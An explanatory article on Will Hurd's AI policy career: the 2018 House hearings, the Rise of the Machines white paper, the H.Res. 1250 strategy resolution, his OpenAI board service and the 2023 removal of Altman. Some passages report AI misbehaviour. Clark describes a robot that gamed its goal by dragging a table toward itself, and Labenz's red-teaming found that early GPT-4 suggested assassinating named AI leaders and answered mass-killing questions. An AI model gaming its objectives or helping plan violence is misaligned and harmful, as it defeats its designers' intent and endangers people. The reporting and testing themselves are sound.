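# Will Hurd and AI policy: the 2018 House hearings, the OpenAI board and the 2023 presidential campaign

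## The 2018 House hearings on artificial intelligence

Will Hurd is an American Republican politician and former CIA officer who represented Texas's 23rd congressional district from 2015 to 2021. In 2018 he chaired three House hearings on artificial intelligence and published a report on them with Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat. The two later wrote a House resolution on a national AI strategy. Hurd joined the board of OpenAI in 2021, left it in 2023, and ran for president that year with a plan that included permits for powerful AI models.

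Hurd studied computer science at Texas A&M University, then spent nine years at the CIA, with postings in Afghanistan, Pakistan and India. After leaving the agency he advised FusionX, a cybersecurity firm. He won his House seat in 2014 and in his first term became chairman of the Subcommittee on Information Technology, an unusual post for a new member. At the first AI hearing he joked about his own training, saying he would be the right man for the subject if it ran on Fortran 77, a programming language from the 1970s.

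The subcommittee belonged to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which checks how federal agencies spend money and run their programmes. A subcommittee chairman can call witnesses, press officials for answers and publish findings, but making the recommendations binding requires legislation. Hurd could also put pressure on agencies through the committee's regular scorecard, named after a 2014 law, FITARA, which graded how they managed their technology. He warned the agencies' technology chiefs that they would soon face a question about AI.

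Two terms recur in the hearings. Narrow AI is AI built for particular tasks, such as translation or image recognition, and all AI in use in 2018 was narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could learn and carry out a wide range of intellectual tasks, not only those it was trained for. OpenAI in 2018 was a non-profit research company in San Francisco whose stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

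### Industry and the agencies

Hurd announced the series of hearings in the House Oversight Committee's notice for *Game Changers* (2018) and said it aimed to keep the United States the world leader in AI. The first hearing, on 14 February 2018, largely taught members what AI was and what it could do. The witnesses were Amir Khosrowshahi of the chipmaker Intel, Ian Buck of NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors used to train AI, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech, and Oren Etzioni, head of the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

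Khosrowshahi asked lawmakers for a "light touch". Etzioni liked the phrase and said Congress should regulate applications of AI rather than the field itself, since nobody can say where ordinary software stops and AI begins. He said self-driving cars needed federal rules because states and cities were already writing conflicting ones. He also called for federal rules on talking toys that pick up what children tell them.

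Isbell wanted algorithms open to inspection, with the training data available and each decision explained. Etzioni wanted this too but thought it would be a mistake to require it by law. He asked whether a parent with a sick child would choose a diagnostic system that explains itself and is right 80 percent of the time or a more opaque one that is right 99 percent of the time. Etzioni made up the figures, so they are not evidence that real systems force such a stark choice, but the trade-off came up again in April.

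Hurd's questions that day were practical. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he asked which basic research the government should fund, what threatened AI systems besides bias and bad data, how an agency with no AI should start using it, and which federal datasets researchers wanted. Isbell answered the last question, "All of them." Thomas Massie, a visiting Kentucky Republican, asked when machines would pass for human. Khosrowshahi guessed more than 20 years. Etzioni thought a machine might fool people sooner, but that true human-level intelligence was 20 to 25 years away or more. Buck compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, then guessed it would take decades.

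On 7 March the subcommittee heard from officials: John Everett of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; Keith Nakasone of the General Services Administration, which buys for the government; James Kurose of the National Science Foundation (NSF); and Douglas Maughan of the Department of Homeland Security. Hurd wanted AI to make every interaction with the federal government quicker, cheaper and more secure. He admitted he had expected to find little AI in use. The officials gave examples, most of them small. NSF was testing software to help pick reviewers for research proposals, and Homeland Security had a system that could block more than 120,000 unwanted calls a month. When Hurd asked how someone at the Census Bureau would learn about such tools, Kurose could only offer to put the bureau in touch with NSF staff.

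At one hearing, Kelly objected that President Trump's budget would cut research outside the Defense Department by 21.2 percent. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Kurose put NSF's core AI research at $122 million and said the agency had not funded another $174 million of AI proposals rated competitive or highly competitive. Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, replied that no agency turns down cash and that somebody has to set priorities. His point is partly fair, but the unfunded proposals Kurose cited had already passed review.

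### OpenAI before the subcommittee

The third hearing, on 18 April, dealt with policy. In its notice, the House Oversight Committee named the appropriate role of government as the central question of the series. Four people testified: Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group; Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director; Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies had founded with civil society groups; and Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard. OpenAI was not yet well known, and the trade outlet FedScoop called it a think tank in *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI's ethical challenges*.

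In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) argued first for norms, meaning shared conventions about what developers should and should not do. He reasoned that the methods governments use to control weapons do not fit AI, because it is software that spreads quickly, runs on standard hardware and is developed all over the world. Developers can, however, change how they behave, for instance by thinking twice before releasing something that others could easily use to cause harm. Clark argued that if researchers, companies and officials settle such conventions early, lawmakers who want rules later will have "templates for law".

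Clark's evidence was that when researchers exposed biased systems, the companies running them had usually made real changes without a law to force them. That is decent evidence about firms with a reputation to protect, but much weaker evidence about the people Clark also warned of, who would use AI for fake videos, propaganda and hacking and have no reason to follow norms.

Clark's proposal on measurement was more concrete. He suggested having one agency lead the measurement of AI and thought that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, might be the logical choice. Another idea was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress from 1972 to 1995. Clark also worked on the AI Index, a Stanford-linked project that tracks progress in the field, and had seen how much information it lacked. Companies kept the performance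 of their self-driving cars secret, robotics had no standard test environments, and there was little information on how widely governments and businesses had deployed AI. When Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, asked how worried people should be about AI in cyberattacks, Clark answered that government measurement would give early warning, so that officials could "make the appropriate regulations before harm occurs".

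Darrell Issa, a California Republican, favored a stricter approach. He said that when the United States led in satellites and nuclear technology, it put export controls (government limits on selling or sending sensitive technology abroad) on anything with a military use, and he asked whether the Commerce Department needed the same authority over AI. Clark called the question one of existential importance but said that such controls "do not really apply here" because AI runs on consumer hardware, takes the form of software, and rests on mathematics that people can learn in high school. Issa was not persuaded, and joked that he must have gone to a different high school.

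Clark was right about the mathematics and the software, but AI also depends on hardware, which has to pass through customs. Two months earlier, Buck had told the same subcommittee that the AI systems of Google, Microsoft and Facebook relied on thousands of graphics processors. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Hurd did not take part in the 2018 exchange. He had opposed export controls on cybersecurity tools as a fundamentally flawed approach, but as a candidate in 2023 he called for strict controls on sensitive AI technology.

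According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Hurd first asked who in government should steer investment in AI. Shapiro replied that the country had to agree on its goals first. In the second round of questions, Hurd asked Clark what the AI equivalent would be of DARPA's prize races for driverless vehicles, which had helped start an industry. Clark wanted many contests, with each agency setting problems from its own data. Hurd then asked how anyone would pick a winner if, for example, 50 teams were working on Medicare overpayments. Clark said the choice of goal is critical because AI pursues whatever goal its designers give it. He suggested scoring the teams on how much they cut the time a person takes to get through the system. This is a poor measure for Hurd's example, since a program that approved every claim immediately would score well without preventing any overpayments.

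When Hurd asked about algorithms that help decide who leaves jail or who might commit a crime, Clark described a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle, but which had learned to drag the table towards itself instead. He warned that a justice system might be relying on a similar trick, and that nobody would have an easy way to find out.

Hurd asked whether an algorithm could be biased in itself or only through its data, and how anyone would detect the bias. Buchanan thought that in many cases nobody was detecting it, and that the first step was to define it. Clark proposed testing each system on the groups least represented in the population it would serve. Lyons added that bias can enter through the data and through the people who build the system, and can also appear in the results.

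Hurd believed the rule with the most agreement was that an algorithm's decisions should be auditable (the official transcript prints "audible"). He asked whether this was the first rule of AI, but no witness said yes. Buchanan returned to Etzioni's trade-off, saying that patients may not care how a system finds a cancer if it does so reliably, but that explanations matter a great deal where bias is a danger. Clark compared AI to disaster responders, who cannot always explain a decision but whose training people trust.

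Hurd also asked Lyons whether general AI was nine months, a decade or twenty years away. Lyons thought it was probably decades away, but said that others on the panel might answer differently. When Hurd asked what stood in the way, she said she was not the best person there to answer. Hurd then moved on to bias without asking Clark, the only witness whose employer was trying to build general AI.

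At the end, Hurd asked each witness what Congress should do. Clark wanted more discussions and specific things to measure. Shapiro said that legislation might be hard to get, but that Congress could pass a statement of its view on a national goal. Hurd and Kelly later used that form for their resolution. Nobody at the three hearings proposed requiring developers to get a permit for an AI model.

### The white paper

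*Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) came out in September 2018. The report divided AI into narrow and general and took all its examples from narrow AI. This was sensible when every witness who gave a date put general AI decades away, but it left out the technology OpenAI existed to build. Clark had attached to his testimony the new OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and expressed concern that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. The report discussed neither the definition nor the concern about a race.

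Hurd and Kelly named four challenges. On the workforce, they cited an Oxford study that put 47 percent of American employment at risk and a study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found a high risk of automation for about 14 percent of jobs in its member states. They recommended more education and retraining without endorsing either estimate. On privacy, they asked agencies to check how existing law applied to AI and to update their regulations where necessary.

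Hurd and Kelly went further on bias. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that some judges used in bail and sentencing. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Hurd and Kelly recommended that federal, state and local agencies using AI for consequential decisions about people make sure the algorithms are "accountable and inspectable", and they quoted Isbell in support. Etzioni's objection is weaker against this recommendation, because it covers government decisions about individuals and would not require every private product to be explainable.

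OpenAI's influence is easiest to see in the fourth challenge, malicious use. Hurd and Kelly relied on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that OpenAI had co-written earlier in 2018, for the forecast that AI would make cyberattacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. They also followed the report in dividing the threat into digital, physical and political security. Kelly had quoted the same forecast when she opened the April hearing, so her side of the subcommittee may have done as much as Hurd's to bring the report into the white paper. Malicious use is also the only challenge for which they made no specific recommendation, beyond telling the government to prepare.

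For regulation they proposed a test, which they introduced with a favourable account of Washington's hands-off treatment of the internet in the 1990s. It has three steps:

1. Identify the risk to public safety or consumers, and ask whether an existing regulatory framework already covers it.
2. If one does, ask whether that framework can deal with the risk adequately.
3. If the risk falls outside existing rules, consider carefully whether to change them or add new ones. The same would follow, by implication, where existing rules turn out to be inadequate.

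One example is software that helps radiologists spot wrist fractures, which the Food and Drug Administration had allowed onto the market that May. A framework for it already exists, because the agency reviews medical products. The next question is whether that review catches the ways such software fails. If it does, no special AI law is needed.

Hurd and Kelly wanted a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products to come, "at minimum", before any new regulation, and they saw NIST as a key player in developing one. This is close to Clark's advice, and they pointed to the AI Index as well, but the idea cannot be credited to Clark alone, because Isbell had also asked for standards and NIST was already working on them. The condition could delay new rules for a long time, since Hurd and Kelly did not say who must agree to the standard or what to do about a serious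 risk in the meantime. The test also does not fit general-purpose models very well, because it starts from a known risk in a known use, and a developer may finish such a model before anyone has settled what it is for. The third step leaves room for new rules, so a permit system was not ruled out, though it was a long way from where Hurd and Kelly began.

They also asked for a steady increase in federal research funding, without naming a sum, and for a national prize competition modeled on DARPA's. They recalled that no vehicle finished DARPA's first desert race, but five completed a 132-mile course eighteen months later. They urged the Senate to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, a bill to make all non-sensitive federal data freely available to the public.

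That bill became law in January 2019, when President Trump signed it as part of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act. The House had passed it in 2017, before the hearings began, so they cannot have influenced that vote. The Senate passed it in December 2018, three months after the white paper. Hurd and Kelly may have had some influence there, but the bill already had other backers, including Intel, and the timing alone does not show that the two changed any senator's mind. Congress later gave NIST a formal role in managing AI risks, in a law that took effect in January 2021. Their influence on that law is even harder to establish, because more time had passed and many other people wanted NIST to have that role.

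### The claim to the first hearing

In 2023 the news site Axios credited Hurd with having chaired the first AI hearing in Congress, then corrected its article, *First AI plan in Republican primary*, to say he chaired the first in the House. An editor's note added that the Senate had held one in 2016. The correction is accurate, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) gives the date as 30 November 2016 and the chairman as Ted Cruz, Hurd's fellow Texas Republican. Cruz's office, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the first in Congress devoted solely to AI.

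Hurd had reason to know this, because the white paper ends with a list of six congressional hearings on AI that includes Cruz's. The earliest House hearing on the list is Hurd's, from February 2018, so the narrower claim is correct. OpenAI had also already testified in Congress by the time of Hurd's hearings. Brockman, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, appeared at Cruz's hearing more than sixteen months before Clark appeared at Hurd's.

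## The national AI strategy resolution and the appointment to OpenAI's board

Hurd lost his chairmanship in January 2019, when the Democrats took control of the House. That August he announced that he would not run again and would work on technology and national security outside government. He could no longer call hearings, so he and Kelly took their work on AI to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington.

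### Writing the resolution

The two announced on 24 October 2019 that they would develop a national AI strategy with the center, according to Federal Times' *Legislators want to know how the government should approach AI* (2019). Over the following year, the center held discussions with people from business, universities, advocacy groups and government, and turned those discussions into four papers on the workforce, national security, research and ethics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) helped with the security paper, and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, helped with the research paper.

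Nine companies, including Amazon, Palantir and Workday, paid for the work, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers*. The center consulted employees of those three companies and of Google, IBM and NVIDIA. It also consulted critics of the industry from the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, none of whom funded the project.

The center supplied much of the resolution's content. Donnellan writes in *A National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is Key to U.S. Leadership* that the center's president, Jason Grumet, counted 50 recommendations and 20 principles taken from the four papers. Hurd and Kelly guided the papers throughout the drafting, so some of the ideas may have come from them.

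The resolution left out many of the papers' specifics. *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, the Bipartisan Policy Center's paper on research, called for federal spending on AI research to reach $25 billion a year by 2025. It put unclassified defense spending on AI research in 2020 at about $4 billion and the White House's request for other AI research at nearly $1 billion, so the target was roughly a fivefold increase. The resolution calls for more investment but gives no figure. The paper also said Congress should convene a task force to set up a shared national pool of computing power and data, while the resolution says only that Congress "should consider" this.

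CSET's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* recommended "carefully targeted and strictly enforced" export controls to keep sensitive AI technology from China. The final text of the House resolution, *H. Res. 1250* (2020), includes a finding that such controls are important and names semiconductors and the equipment for making them. However, the clause on what the country should do only asks it to work with allies to prevent misuse. Clark had argued against export controls on AI in 2018, but by 2020 Hurd was sponsoring a resolution whose findings supported them for hardware, so his call for strict controls as a candidate did not begin with the campaign.

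In *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a speech on the House floor, Kelly (2020) said the resolution was "born out of" the 2018 hearings. The text supports her. One of its findings cites the 2018 white paper, and another is that federal oversight of AI should start with a review of existing regulatory frameworks, as the white paper's test for new rules does. The resolution calls on congressional committees to work out which laws already apply to AI and to look for gaps. It also favours funding regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can try out a product in a small market under a regulator's supervision. It does not mention artificial general intelligence and would not require developers to get a permit.

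Although the resolution treats China and Russia as adversaries, it also calls for the United States to talk to them about AI safety and to set up procedures for communicating in a crisis, so that an AI system used by accident is less likely to start a conflict. Hurd did not mention these proposals in his floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2020). He based his argument almost entirely on competition, warning that Mandarin and the yuan could dominate the global economy.

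### Passage and effect

Hurd introduced a first version of the resolution on 16 September 2020, according to BillSponsor's *House Concurrent Resolution 116* (2020). It needed the agreement of both the House and the Senate, but it went to six House committees and did not advance beyond them. FedScoop's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020) reports that Hurd told an audience that month that he and Kelly were "twisting arms" for more cosponsors. He wanted to turn more than 80 recommendations into separate bills, each as narrow as possible to make it easier to pass. He also wanted to grade agencies on AI with a scorecard like FITARA's.

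On 4 December Hurd introduced a new version, H.Res. 1250, which needed only the House's approval. Kelly and seven other members joined him, four Democrats and four Republicans in all. Four days later Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to take the resolution away from the six committees and consider it at once. The Congressional Record shows no objection and no recorded vote. A single objection would have blocked the request, so the resolution had no determined opponent in the chamber. It is much harder to tell how many members had read it or actively supported it.

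A simple House resolution states the opinion of that chamber. It does not go to the Senate or the president, and it cannot spend money or give an agency a legal duty. Its influence depends on whether other people choose to act on it. In July the National Journal's *As Congress pushes 'piecemeal' AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020) had warned that the recommendations could get lost among all the other commissions and papers on AI, and that Hurd's retirement would make it harder to get them through the committees.

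On the day it agreed to the resolution, the House also passed the annual defense bill, which gave NIST its formal role in managing AI risks and created a White House office to coordinate AI policy and a task force on shared computing power for researchers. Hurd and Kelly had asked for very similar measures, but other members had introduced the bills behind these provisions earlier in 2020, and the defense bill was in its final form before the House took up the resolution. The overlap shows that Hurd and Kelly shared their colleagues' priorities, but the resolution itself probably changed very little.

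### The claim to the first national strategy

As a presidential candidate in 2023, Hurd said in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* that he had "written the first National Strategy for AI". *Dedicated to a better America*, a page on his personal website, goes further and cites the "enactment" of America's first national AI strategy as an example of legislation he got signed into law. This is wrong because the strategy was a House resolution, which presidents do not sign.

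The document can also hardly be called a strategy. Its title refers to the principles that should guide one. Kelly told the House on the day it passed that the country "needs a national strategy now", which suggests that the resolution did not provide one. Grumet likewise hoped that it would lead to a coordinated federal approach.

Hurd's resolution followed earlier federal work on AI strategy. The Obama administration published a National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan in 2016. President Trump issued an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, and his administration updated the Obama plan later that year. The Pentagon also launched an AI strategy in February 2019, as ASME's *Reps. Kelly & Hurd Partner with Bipartisan Policy Center* noted. Hurd knew of the earlier work, since his resolution lists both the Obama plan and the Trump order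 among its findings. He had also been a featured speaker at a Bipartisan Policy Center event in October 2019 where a White House official, Lynne Parker, described the order as setting out the administration's strategy, according to SIFMA's *Bipartisan Policy Center Event on the Future of AI* (2019).

Hurd's best defense is that these documents came from the executive branch and that the 2016 plan dealt only with research, while the resolution also covers jobs, security and ethics. Personal AI (2024), a company whose board Hurd was joining, made a narrower version of the claim, calling him the author of the first national AI strategy bill introduced by a US policymaker. That is also wrong, because H.Res. 1250 is not a bill, and Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz had introduced one in May 2019, the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which they presented as a national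 strategy. Hurd can fairly say that he and Kelly wrote, with a lot of help from a think tank, a resolution in which the House set out what a national AI strategy should contain.

### The OpenAI announcement

OpenAI announced on 3 May 2021 that Hurd had joined its board, four months after he left Congress. Since Clark testified, the company had added a for-profit arm controlled by the non-profit, raised $1 billion from Microsoft, and begun selling access to its language model GPT-3.

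OpenAI (2021) explained Hurd's appointment by saying that its goal of developing general-purpose AI that benefits everyone required "expertise in public policy as well as technology". It called Hurd a leading voice on technology policy who had "coauthored bipartisan legislation outlining a national strategy for artificial intelligence". "Legislation" is a generous term for a non-binding resolution, but the company credited him as a co-author and did not call the strategy the first.

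Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that Hurd "deeply understands both artificial intelligence as well as public policy" and called the combination rare. Greg Brockman, by then chairman and chief technology officer, said that "AI public policy expert" was not a common job title and that Hurd was one of the leading experts. Hurd said the company's scientific advances had blown him away and praised its commitment to developing AI responsibly. The announcement listed his job as managing director at Allen & Company, an investment bank with close ties to the media and technology industries. It did not mention the 2018 hearings, the white paper or Clark's testimony.

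### Why OpenAI chose Hurd

The main argument that Hurd's committee work led to his board seat is that the hearings, the white paper and the resolution gave him his reputation in AI policy. OpenAI cited the resolution, which grew out of the hearings and the white paper. Without the subcommittee, he would have been a former CIA officer with a computer science degree and a record on cybersecurity. That is a good background for a director, but it would hardly have made him one of the leading experts on AI policy.

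The evidence for a personal connection is thinner. Hurd questioned Clark, then at OpenAI, at a House hearing in April 2018, three years before the appointment. Clark left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and went on to co-found a rival, Anthropic. He could still have recommended Hurd before leaving, or left colleagues with a good impression of him, but there is no evidence that he did either. The strategy project offers no evidence of a connection either, because nobody from OpenAI appears among the people the Bipartisan Policy Center consulted, and OpenAI was not one of the companies that paid for it.

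It is unclear who first suggested Hurd. He does not explain it in his 2024 Politico Magazine essay, *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, or in the timeline on his website, which lists Allen & Company, the German Marshall Fund and OpenAI together under 1 March 2021, two months before the announcement. The author note for his 2022 book, *American Reboot*, only lists the seat. Altman and Clark do not seem to have given an account. Allen & Company hosts a yearly gathering of technology executives in Sun Valley, Idaho, so an introduction through the bank is as plausible as one through Congress, but there is no direct evidence that the bank introduced him.

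OpenAI may simply have been looking for people who knew policy. In September 2021 it appointed Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, to its board, citing her expertise in AI policy. The Bipartisan Policy Center had consulted Toner for its papers, so she and Hurd, appointed about four months apart, had both contributed to the same project. That may only reflect how few people worked on AI policy at the time.

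### From overseer to director

Hurd's appointment to OpenAI's board is open to objection because the company had testified before a subcommittee he led, which oversaw the government's use of technology. Officials who expect to work in an industry later may go easy on it while in office, and a company that appoints a former official gains contacts and standing in Washington that its critics lack.

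The hearings themselves raise little concern. The subcommittee did not regulate OpenAI, and Hurd was still running for re-election when Clark testified. The period after August 2019 is more awkward, because Hurd was writing AI policy while planning to leave Congress. He told National Journal that he would keep advocating "American technological leadership", including in the private sector. The resolution's calls for more research money and computing power suited the whole AI industry, including OpenAI. But the resolution singled out no company and was not binding, so Hurd had little to offer a future employer, and there is no sign of a bargain.

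Federal law barred Hurd from lobbying Congress on anyone else's behalf for one year after he left office on 3 January 2021, but it did not stop him from joining a company's board or advising the company privately about Congress. Sitting members also had to notify the House Ethics Committee within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job, and to stay out of matters where the talks created a conflict of interest. That rule would have applied to the OpenAI seat if the talks began before Hurd left office, but neither he nor OpenAI has said when they began.

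The usual reply is that a company building powerful technology needs directors who understand government. OpenAI has kept to that view. In 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, and said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors" (ABC News, *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*). In September 2026 it added Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had since advised the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026).

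The reply is right about the need, but it does not address the worry about incentives. OpenAI could get policy expertise from someone who had never held public power, as it did with Toner, but Hurd could add experience of working inside Congress and the intelligence agencies. That makes his appointment defensible if he used the experience to question the company's management as well as to help it in Washington.

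## Two years on OpenAI's board, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI does not publish its board minutes, and Hurd's only substantial written account of his service is the 2024 Politico Magazine essay. Other directors have said much more, some of it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026.

### The board and its powers

The board Hurd joined ran a non-profit that controlled a company. The company capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not to the investors. They could dismiss the chief executive without consulting even Microsoft, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. They would also decide when OpenAI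 had reached AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

Such a board oversees the managers but does not run the company. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on OpenAI's leadership to keep the directors informed, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

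In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reconstructed the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Three directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. When Hurd arrived, the outside directors were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis of Musk's company Neuralink, and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Toner joined in September, and Karnofsky left that autumn because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. The board then had nine members and did not change again until early 2023.

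In 2023 the board approved a contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Local News Matters (2026) reports that Zilis voted for it. Hurd was also a director at the time, but his vote is not public. Zilis also described a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. The two disclosed this and did not vote, but Zilis still thought the deal was a "major bet on a speculative technology".

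### The GPT-4 briefing

In *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, Hurd writes that he was "freaked out" by the briefing where he first saw the system that OpenAI later named GPT-4. He says he had felt that way only once before in more than twenty years of national security work. He gives no date for the briefing, but it probably took place in 2022, since OpenAI was letting selected customers try the model by August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

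Hurd concluded that GPT-4 was "just the first step" towards AGI, which he expects to be indistinguishable from human thinking. He believes AGI could help with climate change and medicine, but that unchecked AGI could have consequences as irreversible as those of nuclear war. The 2018 white paper, by contrast, focused on narrow AI.

The essay came out in January 2024, three months after Hurd dropped out of the presidential race. By then GPT-4 was famous and OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated its chief executive. The essay is therefore good evidence of what Hurd thought in 2024, but weaker evidence of how he reacted at the briefing. He does not say what he asked there, or whether he wanted OpenAI to do anything differently afterwards.

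Hurd overstates how well OpenAI could predict its progress when he writes that at every meeting its engineers could demonstrate future advances "with mathematical certainty". OpenAI could predict some measures of a large model's performance by extrapolating from much smaller ones, but this method does not predict which new abilities the model will have. Altman acknowledged this in 2023 when he told the Financial Times about GPT-5, "I can't tell you exactly what it's going to do that GPT-4 didn't."

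### What the directors knew

Hurd also writes that the board took AGI very seriously and that a "supermajority" of its conversations were about safety and alignment, or making sure AI follows human intentions. Several of his fellow directors have complained that management left them badly informed.

The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Toner testified she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different version, in which she first heard of it because an employee had asked another director whether the board knew. The news did not come from Altman in either version. Local News Matters links Toner's complaint to the release of "ChatGPT-4", but it appears to confuse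 the chatbot with the later model. Hurd's briefing shows that at least some directors knew about GPT-4 well before its release.

Zilis's testimony comes closest to showing Hurd's view. Robertson and colleagues report her saying that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch on that scale without any communication to the directors. Hurd was on the board, so if she meant this literally, he was among those who objected. But people often say "the entire board" when they mean the general mood of a meeting, and she did not describe anything Hurd said. Zilis also works for Musk and has four children with him, but she was not simply a hostile witness, since she considered Altman a friend and sent him a message of support when he lost his job.

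Altman did tell the directors about some product plans. In an email to the board on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, he said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email became public through the lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison has posted it. ChatGPT may have seemed less important to management, since it ran on an older model than GPT-4 and few people at the company foresaw how popular it would be. That may explain why nobody told the board about it, but the directors still needed to know in order to oversee what the company released.

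The complaint about safety approvals is more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Hurd was still a director, so Altman's statement about the approvals was presumably meant for him too. It is not known whether Hurd ever learned that it was wrong. A dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review arose after he had left.

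Nathan Labenz's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* gives an outsider's view of the same period. Labenz, whose company was an OpenAI customer, got access to GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent two months testing it for dangerous behaviour as a volunteer. The early version did whatever he asked. When he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating AI leaders and named them. OpenAI then gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse such requests, but it still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. Labenz supported releasing GPT-4 but feared that its successor might be too dangerous without better controls, so he took his concerns to a board member.

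The director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but had never used it. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the testing programme for talking to people outside the company and told the director that Labenz could not be trusted. Labenz does not name the director but refers to "her", which rules out Hurd and leaves McCauley, Toner and Zilis. The story is still relevant to Hurd's account because a demonstration arranged by the company can impress or frighten a director without showing how easily the safety controls fail. Hurd does not say whether he tried the model himself.

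Hurd's description of the board and his colleagues' complaints can both be true. Directors can spend most of their meetings on safety and still not know which safety checks the company has skipped. Hurd said the engineers described what future systems might do, while Toner complained about what OpenAI and Microsoft had already done. The board depended heavily on Altman for information about the latter. As a former CIA officer and subcommittee chairman, Hurd should have been well placed to ask for independent confirmation, but no public evidence shows whether he did.

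### Hurd's departure

Hurd writes that he stepped down on 1 June 2023 to seek the Republican nomination, and The Hill's *Hurd says he was 'freaked out' by briefing while on OpenAI board* also gives June. Axios gives July and Loeber gives 13 July, the day Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023), so the July dates probably reflect when the news broke. The first of June is the better date because it comes from Hurd and fits the launch of his campaign three weeks later. It means he served two years and four weeks.

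Tax law bars charities such as OpenAI's non-profit from taking part in election campaigns, but it does not stop their directors from running for office as private citizens. A reader commenting on Loeber's timeline overstates this rule in arguing that it practically forced Hurd to leave. Still, OpenAI would have had to keep his campaign entirely separate from its own work, which would have been awkward for a candidate with a plan to regulate AI.

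Hurd was the third director to leave that year. Hoffman announced his departure in March, citing conflicts with his investments, although his LinkedIn profile dates it to January. Zilis left in March. OpenAI filled none of the three seats. Willison (2023) pointed to a New York Times report that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should replace departed members.

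### The vote to remove Altman

By November the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner. On 16 November, all but Altman and Brockman signed a document to remove Altman, according to The Verge (2026). They announced the decision the next day and also took Brockman off the board. Toner later said they removed Altman because he had not been honest and had resisted oversight. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left the board.

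Loeber suggested that the firing would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been directors. The table shows the result if all the other directors had voted against removing Altman, assuming that removal required a majority of all sitting directors and that the same four voted for it.

| Former directors still on the board | Size of board | Votes needed | Result |
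|---|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | 6 | 4 | Removed, 4 to 2 |
| Hurd alone | 7 | 4 | Removed, 4 to 3 |
| Hurd and one other | 8 | 5 | Not removed, 4 to 4 |
| Hurd, Hoffman and Zilis | 9 | 5 | Not removed, 4 to 5 |

So Hurd's vote alone would not have saved Altman. At least two of the three directors who had left would have had to stay, and everyone who stayed would have had to oppose the removal. If all three had stayed, the four directors who removed Altman would have needed only one more vote.

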